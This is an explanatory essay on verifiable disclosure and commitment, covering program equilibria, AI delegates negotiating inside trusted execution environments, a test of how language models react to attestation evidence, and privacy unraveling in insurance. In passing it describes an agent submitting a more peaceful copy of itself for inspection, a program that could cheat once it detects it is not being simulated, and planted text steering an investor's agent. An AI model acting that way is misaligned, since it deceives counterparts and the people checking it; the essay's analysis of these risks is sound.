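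The theorem assumes that neither side can prove its valuation. If both delegates could prove theirs using matching devices, they could trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's valuation was higher than the seller's, and no gains from trade would be lost. The hard part would be proving what each principal would really pay or accept.

In another example, DiGiovanni and Clifton use a model by Kovenock, Morath and Münster in which two firms compete for a prize and both pay what they bid, much as rival lobbyists do. Each firm privately values the prize at somewhere between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. In one equilibrium neither firm discloses its valuation, though both could, and each gains about $17 on average. With conditional disclosure, they could compare valuations before bidding. The firm that values the prize less would then bid nothing while the other made a token bid,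 and the average gain would rise to almost $33 each. The disclosures would have to be verifiable, because otherwise the firm with the lower valuation would claim a higher one.

### A program that stops simulating itself

A device that cooperates only with one exact counterpart is fragile, because two programs that behave identically would not cooperate if their code differed by a single line. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that responds to what its counterpart would do, however the counterpart's code is written. They call it ϵGroundedFairSIRBot, where SIR stands for strategic information revelation.

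It builds on a simpler program that Oesterheld published in 2019 for games without secrets. With a small probability ϵ, that program cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates its counterpart playing against it and copies the counterpart's move. Without the first step, two copies would simulate each other forever, because each would need the other's answer first. With ϵ at 1%, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 levels on average. The program at the last level cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up to the real decision, so two copies always cooperate. If the counterpart defects, the program defects in return 99% of the time.

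In ϵGroundedFairSIRBot, cooperating means disclosing one's type and carrying out one's part of the deal. The program discloses its type to a counterpart that would disclose in return and would either keep the deal or help punish anyone who broke it. It carries out its part only if all the others disclose and do theirs. Each step also has a small chance of going ahead without the full check, which again ends the regress.

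Private information and additional players complicate this. A program needs everyone's type to carry out the deal, so it sometimes has to cut a simulation short and may then punish a counterpart that would have cooperated. The number of simulations also multiplies at every level, and if each simulation stopped at its own random time, some branch might never end. All the programs therefore read the same random signal and stop together. They cannot detect how deep in the chain they are, because a program that could tell it was being simulated could cooperate there and cheat in the real decision.

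DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a cheat can gain at most (1 − ϵ)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff when ϵ is 1% and 23% when ϵ is 10%. But the program takes longer to run when ϵ is smaller. The proof that it stops relies on the random signal falling below ϵ at two levels in a row, which takes about 10,000 levels on average when ϵ is 1% and about 110 when ϵ is 10%.

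The limit applies only to the cheat's gain, so it doesn't cap the victim's loss. The program discloses unconditionally with probability ϵ, so at 1% it would give its secret to a cheat about once in a hundred encounters. That risk may be acceptable when the secret is a price limit, but not when it is a weak point whose discovery would be fatal.

Later work has extended the approach for games without secrets. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) proves that related programs sharing a random signal can support any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than it could secure alone. Learned behaviour is harder to simulate or read than short programs. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues note that a neural network's parameters are unintelligible to other agents, so they had agents write their strategies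 as source code and used language models to interpret it. The agents solved several simple coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task. The study assumed that agents could observe the whole situation, so no agent had a secret to disclose.

### Where the scheme could fail

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their result as an ideal standard that neither human institutions nor AI systems meet today. One difficulty is that the code an agent shares to prove its commitment may contain the secret that the commitment is meant to protect. A counterpart that reads country 2's program might learn where the weak point is without the disclosure step.

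One remedy is to keep the code for the agent's strategy separate from its private information and share only the strategy. Another is to put copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can read each other completely but cannot act outside it. The copies report only what the agents agreed to disclose, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything more. Sealed hardware or cryptographic computation on private inputs might serve as the box.

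The box works only if the copies are genuine. An agent could submit a more peaceful version of itself for inspection and let the original act. *Conditional Recall* (2025) also notes that an owner may change a program after others have inspected it. A trusted third party could run the agents and certify that the inspected program is the one in operation, but this would not rule out a second, different agent running elsewhere. A commitment in software also binds only what the software controls, so a promise by country 1's delegate offers no protection if generals can order the sneak attack themselves.

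Genuine devices may still be unable to interpret each other's commitments. Commitments can be implicit in the parameters of a neural network, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents will be able to read them unless their developers coordinate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also argues that requiring agents to reveal their source code is impractical and leads to incompatible implementations.

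The countries also have to agree on a deal, which the folk theorem does not determine. If country 1's device accepts only deals that give country 1 all the savings from peace, and country 2's accepts only a split by the chance of winning, the devices do not match and the countries fight. Country 1 may also prefer that nobody could make such commitments, because it averages 0.52 without devices but only 0.48 if the countries split the territory by the chance of winning. Once country 2 has committed to that split, though, country 1 does better to accept than to fight for 0.38. Clifton suggests a partial remedy, in which agents agree in advance on a second bargaining procedure to use if their first commitments clash, and perhaps a third after that.

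### Why secrets stay secret, and a warning

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni classify the reasons why agents might keep information secret even though sharing it would prevent a conflict. An agent may be unable to disclose the information, for instance because the proof would take too much computation. An agent that can disclose unconditionally may have no incentive to, because one of the conditions for unraveling fails. Or it may have an incentive to disclose only part of the information, as when country 2 can prove its strength without revealing its weak point.

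Conditional disclosure is different in this classification. Clifton argues that if agents fail to disclose conditionally and commit themselves, doing so must have been infeasible, because an efficient equilibrium always exists once they can do both. This goes slightly too far as a prediction, since country 1 and country 2 could both have working devices and still fight over which deal to adopt. Clifton's broader account of conflict covers this case separately, as miscoordination.

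Clifton warns that partial progress towards better proofs and firmer commitments may not make conflict rarer, even though the classification might suggest that it would. An agent whose commitments are more credible may be bolder in making threats, some of which it will have to carry out.

Making a threatener more credible can make it more likely that a threat is carried out. Suppose a target would lose 100 if a threat were carried out. By giving in, it would lose an amount that only it knows and that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the target refuses, the threatener follows through with probability *r*. The target gives in when it would lose less than 100*r* by doing so, so it refuses with probability 1 − *r*, and the threatener carries out the threat with probability *r*(1 − *r*). That probability is 9% when *r* is 10%, 25% when *r* is 50%, and zero when *r* is 100%, because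 every target then gives in. Raising credibility from 10% to 50% therefore makes the damage much more common, and the increase is larger still if greater credibility also leads to more threats. Clifton's support for the warning is unpublished modelling, so how often real agents would be in the dangerous range is unknown.

### Merging two agents' goals

AI agents have one option that countries lack for ending a conflict. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which two AIs build a successor whose goal is to follow their treaty. Because the successor would be the one acting, the treaty would not depend on either side keeping its word later.

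The two agents would still have to agree on how much each agent's goals count in the successor. If that depends on how well each would do in a fight, both have an incentive to exaggerate their strength, and the weak type in the war example would claim a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.4. Each could also exaggerate how much it cares about whatever the other would have to give up. Private information is therefore as much an obstacle to a merger as to a peace treaty. Proving these facts by opening one's code is most dangerous just before the merger, while the other agent still exists separately and could use what it finds.

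However, the agents can bargain fairly without giving up their secrets unconditionally. Copies of the two agents could examine each other inside the box and work out the weights, and only the weights would leave. The other side could learn from a weight of 0.8 that the agent is strong, but not where it is vulnerable. If the copies failed to agree, the box would delete what they had learned, and neither original would be more exposed than before. The originals would still need assurance that the copies were genuine and that both originals would hand over control to the successor.

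Clifton expects these obstacles to be greatest early on. Some AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or design a successor. Even agents that could build more transparent successors might decide not to if the work would give a rival time to gain a decisive advantage.

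## An inventor whose idea can be taken once it is shown

An inventor seeking money from an investor is in much the same position as the country with a weak point. The evidence that would get her a better deal is also something the other side could use against her. Her evidence is the idea she is selling, so an investor who reads a full description of it could use it without paying her, unlike a buyer who reads a laptop's test report and still has to pay for the laptop.

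In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) described a "fundamental paradox" in selling information. A buyer does not know what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he has got it for nothing. He may therefore offer what similar information has been worth on average. The seller of an excellent good could get more than the average by showing her certificate, but an inventor can't prove that an idea is excellent without giving it away. Unraveling has to start with the best type, which here has the most to lose by disclosing first.

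Arrow thought the law could solve only part of the problem. Using an idea tends to reveal it, employees take it with them to other firms, and it is hard to define where one idea ends and a similar one begins. He also saw an advantage in ideas being hard to own. Once an idea exists, passing it on costs very little, so society gains most if everyone can use it. But inventors then have little reason to produce new ones.

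### What inventors show without protection

Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, found that an inventor with little wealth and no legal protection can reveal her whole idea to one firm and still expect a sizable share of its value. The firm pays her because she could otherwise sell the idea to a competitor and destroy the firm's monopoly.

She can also reveal only part of the idea. In *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002), two competing firms can use that part for free, and the inventor stakes some of her own money on the success of the rest. Someone with nothing more to reveal would lose the stake too often, so the firms can infer from the free part how much she is holding back, and they bid for it. An inventor with less money to stake has to give away more of the idea.

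When an inventor competes directly with a firm that might copy her, the best inventions can be the most secret. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, found an equilibrium in which inventors patent small advances and disclose them in full, but keep part of each larger one secret. If legal protection is weak enough, they do not patent the largest advances and rely mainly on secrecy. This is the opposite order from unraveling. The rival can still work out how large an advance is, because inventors disclose a different amount for each size of advance, but knowing the size does not let the rival copy the idea.

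### Two agents in a sealed machine

In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) start from a model in which the investor can take whatever the inventor shows and pay nothing. They give the example of John Harrison, the clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea and then struggled for decades to collect his reward. In the model, an idea is worth ω if the investor backs it, and the inventor can get a fraction α of that by developing it alone. She therefore shows nothing and earns αω by developing the idea alone, while the investor gets nothing.

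In their solution, both sides send AI agents into a TEE. The inventor gives her agent the idea, and the investor gives its agent a budget. Inside, the inventor's agent reveals the idea and the two agents negotiate a price. If both accept, the TEE releases the idea to the investor and the money to the inventor. If either declines, the TEE deletes everything. This is another case of conditional disclosure, in which hardware enforces the condition.

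Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents follow the Nash bargaining solution, which here gives each side what it would have without a deal plus half of the extra value that the deal creates. The inventor would have αω and the deal adds (1 − α)ω, so she gets

αω + ½(1 − α)ω = ½(1 + α)ω

Suppose α is 0.4 and the idea is worth $10 million. The inventor could make $4 million alone, and a deal creates another $6 million. She ends up with $7 million and the investor with $3 million.

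The inventor has no reason to hold anything back from her agent, because she gets 70% of the value of whatever it reveals and only 40% of the value of whatever she keeps. The TEE has restored one of the conditions for unraveling, because the investor can now only use what its agent learns to decide what to pay.

A zero-knowledge proof would be a weaker substitute, because an investor may not know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues describe a buyer who wants a forklift and gets proof that the seller's product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, but the product is an elephant. Knowing that an invention has a certain property can also be valuable in itself. During the Second World War, the news that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have been enough to steer rival programs away from dead ends.

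The inventor gets a 70% share only if the investor gives its agent enough money. Suppose ideas are equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $10 million and the investor gives its agent $4 million. Every inventor will still accept a deal, since none could make more than $4 million alone, but those with ideas worth over $5.7 million now get less than 70%. The investor's average gain rises from $1.5 million to about $2.1 million. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that a tight budget can work as a commitment, but reply that the inventor could reveal less. With a $10 million idea, she could sell $5.7 million worth of it for the full $4 million and keep a remainder worth $1.7 million to her. This works only if she can sell the idea in parts.

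### How large a secret the hardware can protect

TEEs are not perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret among machines run by several companies. Any *k* of the companies could reconstruct it together, but fewer than *k* would learn nothing.

The danger is then that *k* companies collude. Suppose they would share the value ω equally, each has an independent probability *p* of being caught, and if any one is caught, they all pay a penalty *C*. They escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so collusion does not pay if

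(1 − *p*)^*k* × ω/*k* ≤ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] × *C*

The largest secret that is safe is therefore worth

*kC*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] / (1 − *p*)^*k*

Stephenson and colleagues give the same threshold, but it does not follow from the inequality they print before it. That inequality uses *p*^*k* as the chance of detection, as if investigators had to catch every colluder separately. With three colluders, a 0.5% chance of catching each and a penalty of $7.5 billion, the correct condition protects secrets worth up to about $340 million, while the printed one would protect only those worth up to about $2,800.

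Their own estimate of the limit, with the same three inputs, is about $1 billion. It is higher because they assume that conspiracies attract extra attention, which raises the chance of detection from 1.5% to 4.4%. They also guess at the penalty, assuming that a company caught colluding would lose its entire share of a future market worth $15 billion a year. Requiring more companies to cooperate raises the limit quickly. If all five companies had to collude, it would be about $950 million even without the extra attention, but a failure at any one of them could then make the secret unrecoverable.

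An inventor whose idea exceeds the limit can reveal part of it. If the limit is $340 million, α is 0.4 and her idea is worth $1 billion, she gets 70% of the first $340 million and 40% of the rest, or about $500 million. She would get $400 million if she revealed nothing.

This calculation covers only companies that have a business to lose. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack called TEE.fail that defeats the latest protections from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, using a small piece of hardware placed between a memory chip and its slot. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. Schneier points out that this hardware is supposed to withstand physical access. Intel acknowledges that two similar attacks can reach the keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key could sign an attestation for a machine that isn't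 sealed. Splitting the secret among companies helps here too, because the attacker would need access to machines at *k* of them.

### Agents that get the price wrong

Stephenson and colleagues also consider an investor's agent that makes random errors in its offers. If it offers too little, the inventor's agent declines. If it offers too much, the investor overpays, but never by more than the budget allows. The inventor cannot lose from this, but half of all deals fail, however small the errors are. The investor's agent can make up for small errors by adding a margin to every offer. If it is never off by more than $100,000, adding that amount would save all the deals.

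Larger errors are a more serious problem for the investor. Suppose again that ideas are worth up to $10 million and α is 0.4, and that the budget is $7 million. A perfect agent earns the investor $1.5 million on average. Without a margin, the average falls to about $0.5 million if errors can reach $1 million in either direction, and to zero if they can reach about $3.6 million.

In the most extreme case that Stephenson and colleagues work out, errors can be twice the budget. If the inventor's share is θ and the best possible idea is worth 1, the investor's average gain is (6 − 11θ)/24. The investor therefore loses money on average if θ is above 6/11, as it is when the inventor's share is 70%. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the mechanism preserves most of the gains even with substantially flawed agents, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which half of all deals fail.

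It may also be optimistic to assume that errors are random. An inventor could plant text in her documents that leads the investor's agent to overvalue the idea, and these errors would all favour her.

Four of the five authors work in industries that could benefit from this technology. Stephenson and Sun are at Pantera Capital, which invests in blockchain companies, Miller is at Teleport and the blockchain firm Flashbots, and Parikh is at the AI company Nous Research. These affiliations are relevant to their suggestion that governments subsidize secure hardware.

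### Whether an agent can tell that it is safe

An agent that does not believe it is in a TEE will keep the idea to itself, even if it is in one. A language model cannot tell directly, because it runs the same way on any hardware and its input is its only evidence of where it is running. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten models respond to different evidence about this.

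Each model played an inventor's agent and replied to an investor's agent that had asked for full technical details. The prompt described the disclosure paradox and the TEE solution. In one condition the model was told that it was not in a TEE, and in another that it was. In two more, it was told that it was in a TEE and had to check the attestation with a software tool, which reported a pass in one condition and a failure in the other. With ten inventions and five runs of each combination, there were 2,000 runs. No run took place in a TEE, and the tool returned a prepared answer.

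Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the ten models tested, scored each reply on the share of the secret details it revealed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Model | Told it is not in a TEE | Told it is in a TEE | Attestation passes | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
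| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Average | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

Every model revealed less after a failed attestation than after the bare claim. A passing attestation raised average disclosure only from 0.445 to 0.468, and three models revealed less after it. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models are reliable at detecting danger but not at verifying safety.

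The small average change comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without them, a passing attestation raises the average from 0.39 to 0.54. Both models scored zero in at least half of their runs after a pass, so using the tool may have disrupted their replies. Comparing a pass with a failure avoids this problem, because the model had to use the tool in both cases. All ten models revealed more after a pass than after a failure, and the average was five times as high.

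Even so, no model followed the theory's recommendation to reveal nearly everything in a TEE and nearly nothing outside it. GPT-5.2 came closest to full disclosure after a pass, but it also revealed more than half of the details when it was clear that the other side could take them. Claude Opus 4.6 revealed little in any condition. Some of this caution may have been sensible, because the prompt told the models to weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks and warned them that real TEEs are imperfect. The score also covered only the first reply, before anyone had mentioned a price.

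Bottazzi and Park call the models partly gullible because they revealed more after being given an unverified claim. But the claim was in the system prompt, where an agent normally gets instructions from its own principal, so believing it was not obviously a mistake.

Bottazzi and Park also got disappointing results in an earlier trial, in which language models negotiated alliances in the board game Diplomacy. They expected sealed negotiations to produce more alliances, but the models exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the models did not understand that they were protected. Another possibility is that failed talks cannot build trust for later rounds if they leave no trace.

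The mechanism needs agents that recognize good evidence, and these models did so unevenly. But an inventor may be able to avoid relying on the model's judgment by having ordinary software under her control check the attestation and hand over the idea only if it passes. She could then instruct her agent to reveal everything, which is a simpler task, though nobody has tested how well models would follow that instruction.

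### Agents that provably forget

The TEE solves Arrow's paradox by making the investor's agent forget. *Conditional Recall* studies this ability more generally by imagining a pill that erases chosen memories. Other people must be able to see who has taken it, because forgetting changes their behaviour only if they know about it. A buyer of secrets could pay in advance, inspect them, and get his money back if he took the pill. Software, unlike people, can erase chosen memories in this way, as long as it has no hidden copy.

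Forgetting can also replace a promise about prices. In one example, a pharmacist sells the same customer a dose of medicine on each of two days. The customer values a dose equally on both days, at anywhere from $0 to $100. A pharmacist who remembers the first day charges $30 that day. On the second day, she charges $60 if the customer bought and $30 if not. Customers with values between $30 and $60 therefore wait until the second day to buy, to avoid revealing that they would pay more. The pharmacist earns an average of $45 over the two days. If she provably forgets the customer overnight, she charges $50 each day and earns an average of $50 in total. The customer's average gain falls from $32.50 to $25, so a seller's offer to forget can leave the buyer worse off.

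Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, simulated a market in which agents with questions to answer read passages from 725 research papers, paid for the ones they wanted and erased the rest from memory. The agents gave better answers when they could read passages before buying than when they saw only details such as titles. The platform enforced the erasure, so the experiment measures the benefit of inspection but doesn't test whether an agent can prove that it has forgotten.

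A seller who allows inspection may still withhold relevant information. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give a numerical example that could describe a new drug. An investor thinks the drug has a 10% chance of working. The inventor has two trial results. The first raises the investor's estimate to 40%, but the second lowers it to 20%. If the inventor's reward depends on how useful the information looks to the investor at the time, she will show only the first result. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting the investor's agent buy further information to help it judge the first result, and then more to help it judge that information.

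Skeptical beliefs would also work here if the investor knew there had been a second trial. In the example, a good second result would have raised the chance to 50%, so an inventor who had one would show it. If the inventor showed none, the investor could infer that the result was bad and put the chance at 20%. Stephenson and colleagues avoid this issue by assuming that every additional detail makes the idea more valuable, but real inventions also come with failed tests.

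### What "no deal" gives away

Deletion erases what the agents told each other, but both principals still learn whether the agents reached a deal. With perfect agents and a large enough budget, every idea of any value sells, so the investor would infer from a failed deal that the idea was worthless. In the version with random errors, half of all deals fail whatever the idea is worth, so the investor learns nothing about its value from a failure.

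When the agents fail to reach a deal, the investor can sometimes infer that the idea is valuable. Suppose the investor's agent can spend at most $2 million, ideas are worth up to $10 million and α is 0.4. An inventor whose idea is worth more than $5 million could make more than $2 million alone, so her agent declines. The investor expected an average idea to be worth $5 million, but now knows that this one is worth between $5 million and $10 million. Without seeing the idea or paying anything, the investor has learned that there is something valuable to find, and may start its own research.

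Lawyers have faced a similar problem in settling lawsuits. A reasonable offer can suggest a weak case, so both sides hold back. Gertner and Miller (1995), in *Settlement Escrows*, analysed an arrangement in which each side submits a secret offer. If the defendant offers more than the plaintiff demands, they settle at the midpoint. Otherwise the offers stay secret, which makes it harder to infer weakness. But a plaintiff who demands $60,000 and gets no settlement still learns that the defendant did not offer more than that.

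An investor could use failed negotiations to learn the inventor's idea by controlling what its agent is willing to buy. Suppose there are three ways to build a new battery, and the inventor has found out which one works. The investor tells its agent to buy only if the first method works. If that negotiation fails, it sends an agent that will buy only the second. After two failures, the investor knows that the third method works and has paid nothing. To prevent this, the inventor could limit the number of negotiations and require an attestation that covers the other agent's instructions as well as its code.

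Random failures would partly hide which ideas are worthless, much as sellers who have no test report make it harder to identify those who are hiding one. Suppose 10% of ideas are worthless, all others would sell, and the TEE cancels one in ten of those deals at random. After a failure, the chance that the idea is worthless is about 53% instead of 100%, but a tenth of the good deals are lost.

Merely negotiating can reveal information, whatever the outcome. *Conditional Recall* gives the example of an oil company whose interest in buying a house suggests that there is oil underneath. Forgetful agents could keep the details of such talks from spreading, but their principals would still know that the talks took place. An inventor also has to tell the investor something before the investor will send an agent. If she says she has a battery with twice the usual capacity, she has already revealed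 that such a battery is possible.

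## A person with a clean record, and everyone else

A careful driver loses nothing by proving that she has never had an accident, unlike an inventor, who can lose her idea by proving how good it is. But her proof can harm other drivers, because an insurer that sees many clean records can infer that anyone who doesn't show one probably has a worse record. In *Unraveling Privacy*, Peppet (2011) argued that easy proof would have this effect on health, driving and credit records, and that giving people control over their data would not prevent it.

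### Why consent is not enough

Companies have long judged people by searching for data about them, such as old debts and past purchases. Peppet expected companies to rely more on verified facts that people supply themselves, such as readings from a monitor in the car or a drug test attached to a job application. He imagined a "personal prospectus", a collection of such records that a person could share with one click. An AI delegate that holds its principal's credentials would serve much the same purpose.

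Most proposals for protecting privacy require companies to get a person's informed consent before they collect or share her data. Peppet objected that giving people this control makes unraveling possible. A driver who controls her record can offer it in return for a discount, and because the insurer knows this, it can charge her more if she doesn't. She may understand exactly what she is agreeing to and still have no good alternative. Privacy scholars had generally assumed that voluntary disclosure harms nobody's privacy, and Peppet thought they would have to give up that assumption.

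One of his students felt this pressure when she discovered that another woman was telling all her interviewers that she did not want children in the next five years. Other female candidates then had to worry about what employers would make of their silence. Employers could not verify the claim, so the student could have said the same thing whether or not it was true. If the other woman had been able to prove it, a candidate who did want children in that period could not have matched her.

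Car insurance was Peppet's leading example, and it has since become a test of his prediction. When he wrote, roughly 10,000 customers had joined a program from the insurer Progressive that recorded their driving and gave careful drivers up to 25% off. He asked how soon refusing a monitor would amount to admitting bad driving. According to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Give Up Your Privacy to Save on Auto Insurance*, many insurers now offer discounts of up to 30% or 40%.

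But the group without monitors did not unravel at the insurer mentioned earlier, which Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied in *Buying Data from Consumers*. Safer drivers were more likely to join its program, as the theory predicts, but drivers were so reluctant to join that the company had to offer large discounts. The evidence is strong but old, covering more than a million customers between 2012 and 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*. Some insurers now collect the data through a phone app or directly from the car, and a delegate could handle the enrolment. Unraveling may now go further if drivers stayed out mainly because joining was a nuisance, but it may not if they disliked being watched.

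### Why firms say little about privacy

The same theory predicts that companies with good privacy practices will advertise them, but few do. In *Does Privacy Want to Unravel?*, Cooper (2023) searched three databases of US television and digital advertisements for mentions of privacy. Apart from sellers of privacy tools and a few others, he found only five online companies whose ads mentioned it: Apple, WhatsApp, Facebook, Sekur and DuckDuckGo.

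Cooper offers several explanations for why companies don't advertise their privacy practices. Customers may not care enough to reward a company for protecting their data. The search engine DuckDuckGo raised its advertising spending by over 80%, but its US market share stayed at about 2.5%. Customers also can't tell whether a company keeps its promises, since most would never notice if it shared their data. Companies may not know how their own practices compare with their rivals'. And some customers may not realize that silence is a bad sign. Cooper points out that all these explanations would produce the same lack of advertising, so we can't tell from the silence alone whether the market is failing or customers have other priorities.

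Most of these obstacles are much weaker when a person discloses to a company. An insurer cares about accidents because it pays for them. A monitor records what a driver has done, so the insurer does not have to rely on a promise. Peppet also expected insurers to be sophisticated enough to draw the right conclusion from silence.

People's uncertainty about how they compare with others is the obstacle that does carry over. Cooper cites research on homeowners who do not volunteer energy audits because they know their own energy use but not their neighbours'. Drivers may be equally unsure whether their record is better than average. An AI agent could remove this obstacle by privately calculating the likely discount and sharing the record only if there was one. That would help the driver but also make unraveling more likely.

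Cooper's evidence that people will pay little for privacy supports the same conclusion. In one study he cites, Americans would pay only $1.82 a month on average to avoid location tracking. If drivers felt the same, a small discount would persuade nearly all the careful ones to accept a monitor. The large discounts in Jin and Vasserman's study suggest that something else also holds drivers back, or that people value privacy more when they choose insurance than when they answer surveys.

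### What disclosure does to insurance

Unraveling hurts people with bad records, but it can also leave everyone worse off on average. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, considered people who own claims to corn, each of which pays out in only one possible future. If someone announces before they trade which future will occur, the owners of the worthless claims can no longer exchange them for anything. Hirshleifer concluded that people who dislike risk would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading.

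Insurance is a trade of this kind. Suppose Ana and Ben each have $100,000, and they know that exactly one of them has a gene for an illness that costs $64,000 to treat. Each is equally likely to have the gene. If they agree now to split the cost, both will end up with $68,000 whoever falls ill.

If a genetic test reveals the result before they sign, the healthy one has no reason to share the cost and keeps $100,000, while the other is left with $36,000. The average is still $68,000, but each now faces a gamble. If their satisfaction grows with the square root of their money, each values the gamble the same as a certain $64,000. In thousands of dollars, the square roots of the two outcomes are 10 and 6, which average 8, and 8² is 64. Each would therefore pay up to $4,000 to keep the result sealed until they had signed.

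This can happen even if no one announces the result publicly. If Ana privately learns that she is healthy, she gains $32,000 by proving it and refusing to share the cost. Her proof also reveals that Ben has the gene, although he has disclosed nothing and may not have taken the test. In a larger group, one healthy person's proof would reveal little about each of the others, but many such proofs together would have the same effect.

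Earlier disclosure can still be worthwhile if it changes what people do. Hirshleifer made the same qualification for information that improves production. If knowing the result early cut the cost of treatment by more than about $6,150, Ana and Ben would both prefer to know, even though they would lose their insurance. Better still, they could sign their agreement before taking the test and have the insurance as well as the cheaper treatment. But if the agreement lasts only a year, the healthy one will leave at renewal.

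Drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study were about 30% safer while the insurer was monitoring them, so monitoring improved their driving as well as sorting them into good and bad risks. But people cannot change their genes to get a discount, so disclosing a genetic risk mostly moves money from unlucky people to lucky ones, unless it leads to better treatment.

### A delegate that can never tell

Ana and Ben could avoid the problem if neither could prove anything. A person might try to arrange this by using a delegate that provably never discloses her record. None of the sources above analyses such a delegate, so the cases below extend the standard theory and are not established results.

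Suppose drivers' expected claims for the coming year are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,000, and competing insurers charge each driver what they expect her to cost. Each driver's delegate holds a monitored record that would prove her exact expected claims. Some delegates run an attested program that can never show the record. Assume for now that the driver has no other way to show it.

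If drivers choose a delegate after seeing their records, those with good records will choose one that discloses them. The choice of delegate then unravels, as it did when sellers chose between honest and dishonest models, and the price for a driver with a silent delegate rises to $1,000. The insurer can learn from this choice even if it never receives any data. Peppet describes one company that gave a discount to teenagers whose cars reported on their driving only to their parents.

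The outcome is very different if everyone chooses a delegate before driving for the first time, when they don't know how good they will be. Choosing a silent delegate then reveals nothing about the driver, and drivers pay $500 on average with either kind, much like the seller who could commit to silence before learning the quality of her good. But a driver with a talking delegate might pay anything up to $1,000, so anyone who dislikes risk would choose the silent one, just as Ana and Ben would sign before taking the test. The attestation has to include the date of the commitment. Otherwise, a driver who had already seen her bad record could claim to have committed earlier.

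In practice, new drivers know something about themselves. Suppose half already know they are careful and will have expected claims below $500, while the other half know theirs will be above $500. Careful drivers who show their records later would pay $250 on average and always less than $500, so none will commit to silence at a price of $500. Only careless drivers will commit, and insurers will charge them $750. Insurers can then infer from silence what drivers knew when they chose their delegates, but nothing they learned afterwards.

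A platform or a government could instead require every delegate to stay silent. Insurers would then learn nothing from silence, and the price would be $500 if everyone had to buy insurance. If buying is voluntary, the safest drivers may leave. Suppose drivers are willing to pay up to $100 more than their expected claims. At a price of $500, those with expected claims below $400 would drop out, which would raise the average cost of the rest and push up the price. Drivers would keep leaving until the price reached $900 and only the riskiest 20% were still insured. For everyone to stay at $500, insurance would have to be worth at least $500 more than expected claims to each driver.

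Silence also reveals less if many people choose it because they value privacy. The formula for sellers with no test report applies here if we replace the sellers who have nothing to show with drivers who would choose a silent delegate whatever their record.

| Who has a silent delegate | What insurers charge them |
|---|---|
| Only drivers who chose it after seeing their records | $1,000 |
| The same, but 10% of all drivers choose it whatever their record | $760 |
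| The same, but 50% of all drivers choose it whatever their record | $586 |
| Everyone, and insurance is compulsory | $500 |

Like the sellers without reports, drivers who withhold their records for privacy subsidize those who do so to hide a bad record. The cost to each of them falls as more people withhold their records for privacy. Having every delegate withhold records by default might have the same effect, because many people would never change the setting.

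Some people withhold good news on principle. Peppet cites a study of about 3,000 applicants to colleges that did not require scores from the SAT, a standard US admissions test. Women and African Americans were more likely to withhold their scores, even when these were reasonably good. The study suggested that they may have thought the test was unfair. A college that assumed anyone who withheld a score had a very low one would have been wrong about many of them.

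All of this depends on the driver having no other way to show her record. If she can email it to the insurer herself, insurers will ask why she has not, even if her delegate is committed to silence. The commitment therefore has to cover the record as well as the delegate. Peppet describes a proposal by Miller and Gao for presidents to keep encrypted diaries that nobody, including the presidents themselves, could read until after their deaths. A president could then refuse to release the diary during a scandal without seeming to hide anything, because releasing it would be impossible. A car could encrypt its driving records in the same way from the first day, but the driver would then be unable to use them to defend herself after an accident.

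### Asking, volunteering and using

The law can also restrict disclosure. Peppet compares rules that stop companies from asking for information, rules that stop people from volunteering it, and rules that stop companies from using it.

A ban on asking does little to stop unraveling, because people with good news will volunteer it. For example, US employers may not ask job applicants whether they are disabled, but applicants without a disability can say so. Peppet quotes the economist Robert Frank, who made the same argument about questions on marriage and plans for children. The line between asking and volunteering would be even harder to draw for AI agents. If an employer's hiring software has an optional field for a health credential, every applicant's agent can infer that the employer would like to see one.

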